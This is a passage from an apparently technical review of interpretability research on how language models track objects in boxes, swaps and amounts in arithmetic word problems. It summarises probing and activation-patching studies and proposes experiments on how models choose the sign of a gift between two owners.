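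The table assumes that a model with incremental tracking stores the new amounts at the full stop, but the model could store them at another token. The probe is the weakest of the three tests, since a linear probe can add the 4 and the 3 itself. Researchers have run similar tests, mostly with text about objects in boxes.

### Looking for the whole state

Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (ICML 2026), using the version of the box task with events from the previous section. Each text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents. Their main model was CodeLlama-13B, and they repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

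The researchers trained three sets of probes on the vector at the last token, "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box held the object, or that none did. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box that the question asks about, and a mention probe predicted whether the object had appeared in the text. Since most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, the researchers scored the probes only on the objects mentioned in it.

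In CodeLlama, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the mention probes also did well. The last token's vector therefore encodes which objects have been mentioned and what is in the queried box, but it has no reliable record of what is in the other boxes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

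This result does not rule out incremental tracking, because a model could keep the full state at an earlier token and bring over only the part it needs. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box labels inside the events for that box's contents at that moment. In CodeLlama, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the last token, the figures were 63% and 57%. But the label probes covered only the final layer. Later tokens can read from earlier layers, so the probes could have missed a state stored in the middle layers.

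A model that tracks a box's state only after reading the question could still process the events in order, in successive layers at the last token. Suppose two events affect Box 1, giving it three successive states. If the model processed them in order, probes for the first state should work best in earlier layers than probes for the last. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence in either model. Probes for earlier states worked in about the same layers as probes for the final one, but less well, as would be expected if they worked only because successive states share many objects. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model processes the events in parallel once it has identified the relevant box.

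The models did poorly in these tests, which gave them no instructions or worked examples. CodeLlama listed the exact contents of a non-empty box in 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many events had affected it. Llama-3.1-70B did much better with two worked examples, reaching 91% when one event had affected the box, but the probes did not cover that condition. Although the test for earlier states used only texts that the model had answered correctly, a model that follows events more reliably might do so differently.

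A probe can also miss information that is present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, changed a single digit in arithmetic questions and looked for its trace at the last token. A probe that compared variants of the same question identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified it 12% to 27% of the time, and no more than 52% after training on 45,000 questions. This is less of a concern for the box task, where all the texts follow one template, because the standard probe read the numbers almost perfectly when Merin's prompts differed only in their numbers.

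### Adding an object

A model that doesn't build up the state must account for each event in some other way. For additions, Tang and colleagues found that the model treats "Put the watch into Box 1" much like the original sentence "The peach is in Box 1". They used path patching to find the attention heads that retrieve the peach and those that retrieve the watch. Both circuits had the four groups of heads described in the section on fine-tuning.

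The two circuits shared many of the heads that find the object's position and fetch the object at the last token, but few of the heads that work at the box labels. When the researchers exchanged one group of heads at a time between the circuits, though, the heads that read the clause worked well as replacements for each other. The model seems to bind the watch and the peach to Box 1 with different heads that do the same job.

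The two circuits also pass on positions in the same form. Tang and colleagues identified the directions that carry an original object's position and copied only the activations along them from another text. This redirected the model's choice of an added object just as well as its choice of an original one. Directions identified from added objects also redirected the choice of original objects.

A model can find each object separately and still fail to report both. After one addition, CodeLlama's first word was a correct object in 91% of texts, but its full answer was right in only about 19%. It usually named only the original contents or only the added object. A model listing a peach and a watch can name the peach first and retrieve the watch afterwards, but a model adding 4 and 3 has to use both numbers to produce a single answer.

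### A tag that ignores the box

Removals are harder to explain because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama gives each object as the next word, with and without a removal in the text. Adding a removal raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object's score rose less than the others', so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the removal was from a different box than the one in the question.

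To find out what causes this, they trained probes to classify every pair of a box and an object as absent, present or removed. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read the status of the jar in Box 2 at both "jar" and "2". The researchers then erased this information at one token and one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" had no such effect, although the probes had read the status more accurately there. The model evidently relies on a tag that marks the jar as removed, not on a record that the jar has left Box 2.

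Word order may be part of the reason, since the vector at "jar" can't yet contain the "2" that follows it. In all the study's texts, the object comes before the box. In "Alice gives Bob 3", both names come before the number, so the vector at the 3 could contain the giver and the receiver. Whether models then use a more specific tag is unknown.

When an object had been added to a box, erasing the mark for "present" at the box label made the model leave out that object but still list the original ones. Erasing the mark at the object itself often made the model instead name an object next to the right one in the text. When an object moves, the model uses both mechanisms, tagging the object as removed and marking the destination box to show that the object is there.

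The model has to collect the removal tags from separate sentences when it answers, because they don't accumulate into a list of everything removed. After several events, probes at the latest box label could not recover which objects earlier sentences had removed, though the tag at each object stayed readable however many events came before it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the fading of information at the box label may explain why written reasoning helps, since each written step covers a shorter stretch of text.

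Ignoring the box is harmless in the standard task because each object is in only one box, so removing the jar from Box 2 is the same as removing it from the story. The ranking pattern also appeared in most of the other models tested, including some without special training on code. In those models, too, removing an object from the queried box lowered the object's rank more than removing it from another box did. The models may therefore have a second mechanism that takes the box into account but is too weak to override the tag.

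### Three failures that follow from the tag

If the tag applies to the whole story, models should make mistakes that the standard task never exposes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The failure rates below give the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the tagged object. For those texts, the researchers then erased the tag at one layer, and the repair rates give the share in which the object came back:

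| Event and question | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1 and put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

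The failure rates alone would be weak evidence, because CodeLlama often leaves out objects for other reasons. The repairs show that the tag causes most of the failures in the first two cases. In the second case, the repair would reduce CodeLlama's failures from 56% of the texts to about 15%. These results are for the most effective layer, which makes the repairs look somewhat better.

Putting the peach back is different because the model has to take into account that the addition came after the removal. Erasing the tag doesn't supply this information, which may be why the repair rarely worked in CodeLlama. Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever failed here, so its repair rate of 50% is based on only about three texts.

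The text about the two pills is the closest case to a story in which everyone holds apples. Two places hold things with the same name and one of them loses something, which is common in word problems. The hat text, by contrast, describes an impossible removal, and the peach text describes something that leaves and comes back.

Suppose Alice has 7 apples, Bob has 4, and Alice loses 3. The question is how many Bob has. If the model attaches the loss to "apples" without regard to their owner, it might subtract 3 from Bob's amount and answer 1. The comparison with the pill is only an analogy, because a pill is either in the box or not, and a tag that suppresses the word "pill" couldn't turn 7 apples into 4. For amounts, the model would need to mark the 3 as a loss and tie it to Alice. Nobody seems to have looked for such a mark.

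### Redirecting the search after a swap

A swap resembles a gift more than a removal does, because it affects two holders. Oh and Demberg used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the model has to say what R contains.

A model with incremental tracking would bind the sock to R and the rabbit to S as soon as it reads the swap. Oh and Demberg propose that the model instead keeps the original pairs and changes where it looks when the question comes. If the boxes have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, swapping boxes i and j gives the remapping

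ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box.

The question about R starts from ID 0. The swap maps this to ρ(0) = 1, so the model retrieves the object with ID 1, the sock. The model doesn't need a new list of the boxes' contents to do this.

One of their tests resembles the second row of the table of predictions. They copied a vector from a text with a different arrangement, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon after "Answer". Copying at the full stop had a limited effect, confined to the box in question, while copying at the colon had a much stronger effect for questions about all three boxes. Some information about the swap is therefore available before the question, but apparently not the complete new state.

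The previous section described the circuit of 38 attention heads that performs most of this task in Gemma2-9B. The circuits in the other three models had 40 to 83 heads and reached accuracies of 0.71 to 0.91. The 42-head circuit in Llama3.2-3B matched the full model's accuracy of 0.71, and the one in Llama3.1-8B reached 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the full model.

Within the circuit in Gemma2-9B, one group of heads appears to determine which place in the list the model looks up. To test this, Oh and Demberg wrote a second text in which Box S comes first, with an egg, and Box R comes second, with a tree. After the boxes swap contents, R contains the egg, the first object in the list. They copied the heads' attention weights from this text into the run on the original. If the heads point to a place in the list, the model should then favour the original's first object, the rabbit. The rabbit's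 score rose by 6.79, which makes it almost 900 times more likely relative to a word whose score stays the same.

For comparison, copying attention weights from a text that had different objects but required the same position in the list raised the score of that text's object by only 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a position in the list rather than the object at that position.

As the section on binding mentioned, Gemma and Llama models differ in where these heads hold the binding IDs. If a head matches the ID in its query with the IDs in its keys, changing either should redirect its attention, and changing both should leave it where it was. The table shows how often the heads' strongest attention moved to the other ID:

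| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 47% | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 4% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1% | 30% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6% | 36% | 27% | 12% |

Only Gemma2-9B clearly shows the expected pattern. In the Llama models, changing the query does little, and changing it along with the keys doesn't cancel the effect of changing the keys. The evidence for a difference between the two families therefore comes mostly from one of the two Gemma models. On another measure, the average shift in attention, Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern as Gemma2-9B, but far more weakly.

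Remapping would work for amounts if Alice and Bob swapped all their apples, since Bob would then have the 7 apples that Alice has in the text. A gift is different because the recipient's new amount is usually not one that the text states for anyone. The difference doesn't show in the apple story, where treating the gift as a swap also produces 7. In the carrot story, treating the gift as a swap would leave Daniel with Stephen's 72 carrots instead of the correct 38.

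### Models trained to combine changes

Transformers can combine successive changes across their layers if they are trained to do so. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to give the current order of three or five objects after every rearrangement in a sequence of 100. Most of the models were Pythia models with 160 million parameters, already pretrained on ordinary text.

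The researchers considered four methods:

| Method | How it works | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | Grows with the number of rearrangements |
| Parallel | Computes the result from all the rearrangements at once | A fixed number |
| Associative | Combines neighbours, then combines the results | Grows by one each time the sequence doubles |
| Parity-associative | First determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then works out the rest associatively | Like the associative method |

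The associative method works because a₀a₁a₂a₃ gives the same result as (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). In each layer, a token's vector covers twice as many rearrangements as in the layer before. Seven layers can therefore cover up to 128 rearrangements, whereas the sequential method would need about 100 layers for 100. The intermediate vectors hold the combined effect of part of the sequence, not an arrangement of the objects.

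To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement so that the model gave a different final order. At one layer, they then restored the original vectors from the start of the sequence up to some point and checked whether the original answer came back. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected if the model used one of the associative methods. The length of the sequences whose states probes could read also grew exponentially with depth.

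Some models matched the associative method, and others matched the version that starts with odd and even. None showed signs of the sequential or the parallel method. Models that had learned the associative method generally did better on sequences longer than those in training, but all of them eventually failed abruptly. Which method a model learned depended mostly on its design and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. The researchers note that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence for a method, and leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

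Tang and colleagues found no comparable build-up in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B. They suspect the main reason is the wording of the box task. The answer is a word that already appears in the text, and each event names the object it concerns, so a model can often succeed by finding the right words without working out the states in between. In the rearrangement task, no earlier token contains the final order.

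Training probably matters too. Li and colleagues' models had to output the state after every change, which rewarded them for computing it. A language model reading a story rarely has to report what everyone has after each sentence.

On this explanation, tracking amounts resembles both tasks. The text names the owners and the numbers, as in the box task. But the answer is usually missing from the text, as in the rearrangement task, so the model can't answer just by finding the right words.

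Amounts would also suit the associative method. Suppose Bob has 4 apples, gains 3, loses 1, gains 5 and loses 2. A model could combine the first two changes into +2 and the last two into +3, then combine those into +5 and add Bob's 4 to get 9. This even works for events that depend on the current amount. In the notation of the first section, an event that turns x into m₁x + b₁, followed by one that turns x into m₂x + b₂, has the combined effect

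x → m₂m₁x + m₂b₁ + b₂.

If Bob has x apples, gains 3 and then gives away half, he ends up with x/2 + 1.5. A model could combine the two events into this formula without knowing x or tracking how many apples Bob has after each event. No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models do this with stories.

### What carries over to amounts

The findings on binding and searching apply most easily to arithmetic word problems. If a model treats "put the watch into Box 1" as another binding, it could plausibly bind the 3 in "Bob buys 3 apples" to Bob in the same way and later retrieve it along with the 4 he already had. The rest of the account is less certain to apply, because the events in the box task are simpler.

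Let x be 1 if the watch is in Box 1 and 0 if it is not. Putting the watch into the box makes x equal to 1, and removing it makes x equal to 0, whatever x was before. Both events have m = 0, as does "Bob now has ten apples". A model therefore needs only the last event involving the watch to determine whether it is in the box. A gain or loss has m = 1, so a model needs every event to get the right amount.

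*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks overwriting a variable (x = 4) as easier in theory than a self-referential change, which depends on the variable's current value (x = x + 5). Its benchmark, StateBench, tests both in sequences of assignments, along with swaps between two variables. Some restricted versions of transformers can handle certain overwriting tasks at any length but cannot handle self-reference. A gift in a word problem involves two self-referential changes, one to the giver's count and one to the receiver's.

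The experiments partly support this. Commercial models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, did well on overwriting but fell to chance on the other two kinds when the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Those inputs are at least a hundred times longer than a typical word problem, so the result is weak evidence about how models handle a story with two or three gifts. StateBench's arithmetic also returns to zero after a maximum value, unlike a count of apples.

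Direct evidence on when models combine numbers comes from problems without a story. Merin used two-step problems in which a = k ± b and b is itself the sum or difference of two digits. For example, if b = 4 + 3 and a = 9 − b, then a is 2. Here b corresponds to Bob's amount after a gift. If the model computes b as it reads b = 4 + 3 and carries the result forward, then replacing the vectors after that equation with those from a problem where b is 5 should change the answer to 9 − 5 = 4.

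Merin tested the model when it answered directly, using only problems that it had answered correctly. Replacing the vectors at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer, at every layer, changed the answer to the predicted one in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the vectors at one of the original digits had the corresponding effect in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method could detect information that the model uses. The model apparently did not carry b forward as a separate number, which is what deferred aggregation predicts.

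The replacement transferred the other problem's final answer in about 8% of the pairs whose answers differed. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, so the model may start the final calculation slightly early. The result is for bare equations, and the model could be more likely to keep an amount up to date in a story.

Evidence for incremental tracking comes from a counting task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models how many identical items a list contains. Each item adds one to the total, but the total is never stated in the list, much as Bob's new amount is never stated in the apple story. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear probe could read the count at every depth they tested. In early layers, its rounded output matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time.

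They then replaced the vectors of the last few items with those from a list of a different length, and the model's count continued from the other list's count. The earlier items were still in the text, so a model that counts everything only after reading the question should not have been affected so easily. The vectors of the last few items must have contained something like a running total. The same replacement also changed the state that the model reported in an object-tracking task. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that models don't combine the events until the question.

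The results may disagree because the tasks differ. Counting a list of identical items is easier than tracking Bob's apples because there are no owners to keep apart, every change is +1, and the count rises with the length of the text. The object-tracking result is harder to reconcile with deferred aggregation, but it came from other models and from replacing several tokens' vectors at once, whereas Tang and colleagues used probes at single tokens to look for the state. A model could also spread the state over several tokens, or keep a running total only when the text makes this easy.

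For a short story about gifts, deferred aggregation has somewhat better support, because the results of the box, swap and two-step arithmetic experiments all favor it. But none of these experiments combines owners, events and amounts in one text. The last test in the table of predictions would combine them, and would be the most informative experiment to run next.

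## How amounts are selected and combined into an answer

A model that doesn't combine the amounts until it reaches the question must select the relevant ones and choose an operation at the end of the prompt. To answer 7 in the apple story, it must ignore Alice's 7 and add Bob's 4 to the 3 that Alice gave him. Lookbacks could explain how the model finds the two numbers. Its choice of addition is harder to explain, because the text doesn't contain a plus sign.

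The sign depends on Bob's role as the receiver, and only the question shows that Bob's amount is needed. Unless the model has already computed both new amounts, it has to match the name in the question to a role in the gift and use that role to choose between adding and subtracting, all within one direct answer.

### Setting up the calculation and carrying it out

A wrong answer can come from choosing the wrong calculation or from getting the right one wrong. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested these two skills separately. They used Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of school problems that take two to eight steps. Each model worked on four versions of every problem:

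| Version | Example | Expected answer | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculation only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Expression with numbers | Same story as the original | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Expression with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

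The last column gives the average increase in accuracy, over four of the models, when they could write out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, the models did better on both expression versions than on the bare calculation, but they still made many errors. When the story used letters, Llama-3 8B gave the right expression for 45.7% of the problems and the largest Qwen model for 76.8%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often fail to answer such problems directly because of the arithmetic, not because they misunderstand the story.

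The comparison somewhat favours the expressions, because the model runs through all its layers for each token it writes, and an expression takes more tokens than a short number.

The result also doesn't hold for simpler stories. Cheng and colleagues ran the same tests on SVAMP, whose problems need only one operation but may include irrelevant numbers. In one, Paco has salty and sweet cookies and eats some of each, and the question is how many salty ones he has left. Even the smallest models did well on the bare calculations, often better than on the expressions. A gift story is this kind of problem. Almost any model can add 4 and 3, so a model that gets Bob's apples wrong has probably selected the wrong numbers or the wrong sign.

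### The operation arrives before the numbers

A model that can write "4 + 3" on request may not form that expression when it answers directly. To find out what happens during a direct answer, Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 short problems and measured, at each layer, which words the vector at the last token of the prompt made more likely as output.

In Llama-3 8B, words for the right operation, such as "+" or "add", became more likely around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers reached the last token around layers 15 and 16. The result appeared from about layer 18 onward, mainly through the component that processes each token separately. Two Qwen models followed the same sequence in later layers.

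Activation patching confirmed the order. In one example, the first story requires 5 + 3 = 8 and the second 11 − 7 = 4. Cheng and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the first story into the run on the second, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer that becomes more likely | What the vector supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 11 + 7 = 18 | The operation |
| 15–16 | 5 + 3 = 8, while 18 becomes less likely | The operation and the numbers |
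| 18 | 5 + 3 = 8, almost certain | The result |

The 18 is the important result because it is not the answer to either story. The model must have used the addition from one story and the numbers from the other.

In a second experiment, the first story used letters instead of numbers, so it could supply an operation but no amounts. When Cheng and colleagues copied the vector from a story that requires x − y into one that requires 5 + 3, the model then preferred 2 to 8 as the answer. This worked about equally well when the two stories had nothing in common, and the researchers could also change addition to multiplication or division. The operation is therefore separate information that the model can apply to whatever numbers a story contains.

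These stories don't show that the sign follows from a person's role. In a typical pair, someone owns stuffed animals, and either a relative sends them more or they give some to a younger sibling. The question is always about the same person, and the verb changes along with the sign. A model could therefore learn that "sends them more" means plus and "give" means minus. That rule would fail in the apple story, where "gives" means minus for Alice and plus for Bob.

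### Everything at the last token

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show what arrives at the last token, but the model could also do part of the calculation elsewhere. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how much work the other tokens have to do. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers between 0 and 100 and restricted the model in three ways:

1. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with an average over many sums that had the same token in the same place but other numbers elsewhere. In 42 + 20 + 15, the vector at the 20 could then still show that it is the second number in a sum, but it could not contain the 42 or the subtotal 62.
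2. In the next two layers, the last token could read from all the others, which could no longer read from one another.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token could use only what it already had. (Throughout, every token could also attend to the marker at the start of the text, because the model breaks down without it.)

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the intact model got right. It had nowhere to keep a running total before the last token, so it evidently doesn't need one. The short period of reading mattered in the intact model too. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from reading the others in the first of those two layers, accuracy fell sharply on all eight types of calculation they tested. A handful of attention heads did most of this reading, and three of them attended to the first, second and third number respectively.

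Each number can also arrive with its own sign. In Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model, the same restrictions preserved 96.7% of the correct answers to problems of the form A − B + C, the form of a story with a loss and a gain. In Llama-3-8B they preserved only 31.2%, but that model solved fewer than a third of these problems even without the restrictions.

For bare sums, this is strong evidence for deferred aggregation, and it agrees with Merin's finding that models don't carry forward the result of a first equation. However, it shows only that a model doesn't need early subtotals, and the intact model may still compute them.

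Stories are another matter. Mamidanna and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the same two operations in other wordings:

| Prompt (A and B are numbers) | Intact model's accuracy | Share of correct answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| The difference of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 99.8% | 0.5% |
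| John has A cookies. He gave Jane B cookies. John now has | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| A line of Python that sets a and b and prints a − b | 100% | 2.0% |

The restricted model handles words but fails almost completely when the numbers are assigned to owners or variable names. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding stories and programs requires additional components.

The experiment doesn't show what those components do. The averages came from prompts of the same type with different numbers, so they presumably still contained John, Jane and the word "gave". But they could not contain a number that had moved from its own token to a later one, such as "cookies" or a full stop. The model may need to move the number to a later token first, or it may need more than two layers to find the right number. We would expect the second explanation if the lookback account is right, because that account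 involves two searches in succession.

The addition itself may well happen in the same place in stories. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which used real stories and a closely related model, the numbers also reached the last token around layers 15 and 16. But only one owner's amount mattered in those stories.

### Four stages in longer problems

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extended the two-part account to problems with several steps. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. According to Qu and Gomes, the model turns this into an answer in four stages:

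| Stage | Ends at layer | What the last token holds by then |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | The structure of the story, without Janet or the ducks |
| Operation planning | 36 | (x − y − z) × u |
| Operand binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

(Binding here means inserting numbers into a plan, not linking a value to its owner.)

The boundaries come from comparing the last token's vectors across many problems. Some problems shared an outline and differed only in names and numbers, while others had different outlines. At layers 22 and 36, the vectors of problems with different outlines grew less alike, but those of problems with the same outline stayed just as similar. At layer 40, the vectors of problems with the same outline also began to differ, which suggests that each problem's numbers had reached the last token.

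Probes supported most of this interpretation. At layer 22, probe accuracy for words such as "Janet" and "ducks" fell from 0.78 to 0.53, about chance, while operations became easier to decode. Accuracy for the numbers jumped from chance to 0.77 at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer rose gradually to 0.93 at the last layer.

No probe showed a change at layer 36, so the evidence for the planning stage comes from patching. Qu and Gomes paired problems with longer versions that require one more operation. When they replaced all the vectors in the longer problem's text with those from the shorter one, the effect was complete in the layers before 22 and had mostly disappeared by layer 36. By then, the model had apparently extracted the information it uses to select the operations.

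The stages appeared in the same order in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. This order also matches the one found in shorter stories, where the operation comes before the numbers. However, the layer-by-layer results for direct answers come only from problems that the model solved. Llama-3.3-70B solved just 24% of the problems without written reasoning, and it may process the other 76% differently.

### Where the names go

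If the last token no longer encodes the name "Bob" by layer 22 and receives the numbers only at layer 40, the model must use something other than his name to select his 4 instead of Alice's 7.

The model could still settle ownership after the names drop out, because the probes read only the last token. Earlier tokens can keep the link between the 4 and Bob for as long as the model needs it. The last token needs only a pointer to the right person, such as "second person" or "receiver". Prakash and colleagues found an order-based pointer that was still active well after layer 22 in an older Llama model with the same number of layers, though their stories were about drinks.

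The data don't show whether the model solves gift stories this way. The probe for names tests whether a word occurs in the problem, not whether the question is about that person or which number belongs to them. A problem like Janet's also has no other person the model could confuse her with.

Qu and Gomes came closer to measuring ownership when they repeated the test on SVAMP and separated names attached to a number from decorative names. But they report the drop at layer 22, from 0.71 to 0.51, only for the decorative names. Alice and Bob are both attached to numbers in the apple story, so the figure for attached names is the relevant one.

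Another result suggests that the last token can recover names from earlier tokens after they have faded. When the model was about to write out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy on names fell only to 0.68 at layer 22 and rose again at layer 40, presumably because the model would need the names in its text.

Researchers could settle the matter by training two new probes at the last token on stories about two owners. One probe would predict the person the question names, and the other would predict that person's role in the gift. If the first probe fails after layer 22 while the second still works, the model has replaced "Bob" with "receiver", the role that determines the sign.

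### A clause that spoils the plan

An irrelevant clause can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. In the apple story, the clause "Bob picked 2 of his apples yesterday" would leave the answer at 7, but a model might add the 2 and get 9.

Qu and Gomes added clauses like this to a large set of problems. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 95% to 78%. Neutral clauses with the same numbers lowered it only to 90%, so most of the drop occurred because the distracting clauses seemed relevant.

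To find the stage that fails, they took problems that the model got right with the neutral clause and wrong with the distracting one, and copied the text's vectors from the neutral version into the distracting version. Copying them in layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The error therefore occurs during operation planning, when the model forms a plan that has a place for the irrelevant number, rather than later, when it would insert numbers into the plan.

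They then identified 297 attention heads between layers 23 and 36 that pass on information from the distracting clause. Some make the model more likely to use the clause, while 134 make it less likely. Doubling the output of those 134 heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for random heads.

Switching off all 297 heads reduced accuracy to 2% on ordinary problems that the model had always solved. In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide. Without the heads, the model computed the time per mile correctly but then answered 398 for the whole city instead of 5,572. Two annotators who did not know which heads were off classified 91% of such failures as planning errors.

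Switching off random heads left accuracy at 98%, but those heads came from layers outside the planning stage. Switching off any 297 heads from the middle of the network might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the result is stronger evidence that the middle layers matter than that these particular heads do.

### Operands that the model has to look up

Of the two numbers in 4 + 3, the 3 is in the sentence about the gift, while the 4 is in an earlier sentence and the model has to find it through Bob's name. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied the same combination in a two-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. Its input assigns numbers to letters and ends with an addition, such as f = 17 and f + 19, which makes 36. Either part of the addition can be a letter or a number. (Sums start again from zero at 59, as minutes do at 60.)

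The first layer copies the letter in front of each assigned number into that number's vector, so the vector at 17 contains both 17 and "f". It also copies the two parts of the addition into the vector at the final equals sign. The second layer uses the "f" from the addition to find the number labelled "f" and copies the 17 to the equals sign. The next component then adds the two numbers.

That component works the same way however the numbers reach it. Its input is nearly identical for "17 + 19" and for "f + 19" with f = 17. When Exoo and colleagues ran only the path from two fetched numbers to the output, it got 99.94% of all possible additions right. The network also learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up the values of letters.

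Because the two skills are separate, the network could combine them in new ways. Exoo and colleagues never put certain letters in the first position of the addition during training, but the network later solved 99.6% of problems with those letters there. If language models are built similarly, a model that can add 4 and 3 and can find Bob's amount wouldn't have to learn separately how to add to Bob's amount. But the small network only did addition, so it never had to choose between adding and subtracting.

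The assigned numbers were all stated outright. The task becomes harder when the model must compute the operand first, as in "Bob had 2 apples and got 3 more, and Alice has one more than Bob". Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used equations with this structure, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. They trained separate probes for every token and layer of Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the best accuracy for each variable, before and after the model began to write out its steps:

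| Variable | Operations needed | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, if B = 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B, if B = 2 + 3 | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, if A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |

A value stated in the problem is available at once. A value that takes one calculation is available at once about half the time, and a value that takes two almost never is. Several other models had almost exactly the same 17.8% for A, so the probes were probably just predicting the most common answer.

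Once the model had written "B = 5", it used that text. Replacing the vectors of the original equations had little effect on the final answer, but replacing the vectors of the written steps often changed it.

Kudo and colleagues also tested direct answers, and the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77.8%. The probes for A were right 40.8% of the time before the answer began and 80.7% afterwards, while those for B went from 69.1% to 79.2%. Neither reached the 90% that Kudo and colleagues required to say that the model had computed a value. But a model that gets more than a fifth of the problems wrong can hardly contain the right values 90% of the time, so 80% is about as much as one could expect.

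The rise for A fits deferred aggregation, since the final value appears mainly when the model has to produce it. B is less clear, because the model may often compute it early, or the probes may be doing some of the addition.

### An experiment on Bob's role

None of these studies takes a story with two owners, changes one person's amount or who gives and who receives, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Qu and Gomes come closest for amounts, but they exchanged all the numbers in a problem at once. Cheng and colleagues come closest for roles, but they followed only one person's amount.

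To test the role, researchers could use a second story in which the gift goes the other way. Alice has 20 apples, Bob has 15, and Bob gives Alice 6, which leaves him with 9. Both stories use the word "gives" and both ask about Bob, but he is now the giver. The researchers would copy the last token's vector from this story into the original, one layer at a time. Each possible answer has a different explanation:

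| Answer to the original story | What the copied vector supplied |
|---|---|
| 4 + 3 = 7 | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 4 − 3 = 1 | The minus sign |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | The size of the gift |
| 15 + 3 = 18 | Bob's starting amount |
| 15 − 6 = 9 | The sign and both numbers, or the finished answer |

If gift stories follow the order Cheng and colleagues found, the answer should change from 7 to 1 in the layers that carry the operation, and then to 9 once the numbers have arrived. An answer of 1 would be strong evidence that the model derives the sign from Bob's role, because the verb and the person in the question are the same in both stories. Some of the stories should say "Bob gets 3 from Alice", to check that the sign doesn't depend only on whose name comes first.

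To test a single amount, the researchers could replace Bob's starting amount, as in the previous section, and also ask about Alice in a separate prompt. The answer for Alice should still be 4. If it changed, the replacement would have affected more than Bob's amount.

Researchers could also test whether the vectors for the gift sentence specify who gives and who receives, by replacing them with vectors from a version of the original problem in which Bob gives Alice 3. If they do, Bob's answer should change from 7 to 1 and Alice's from 4 to 10, with the total still 11.

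## How accurately models follow gains, losses and transfers

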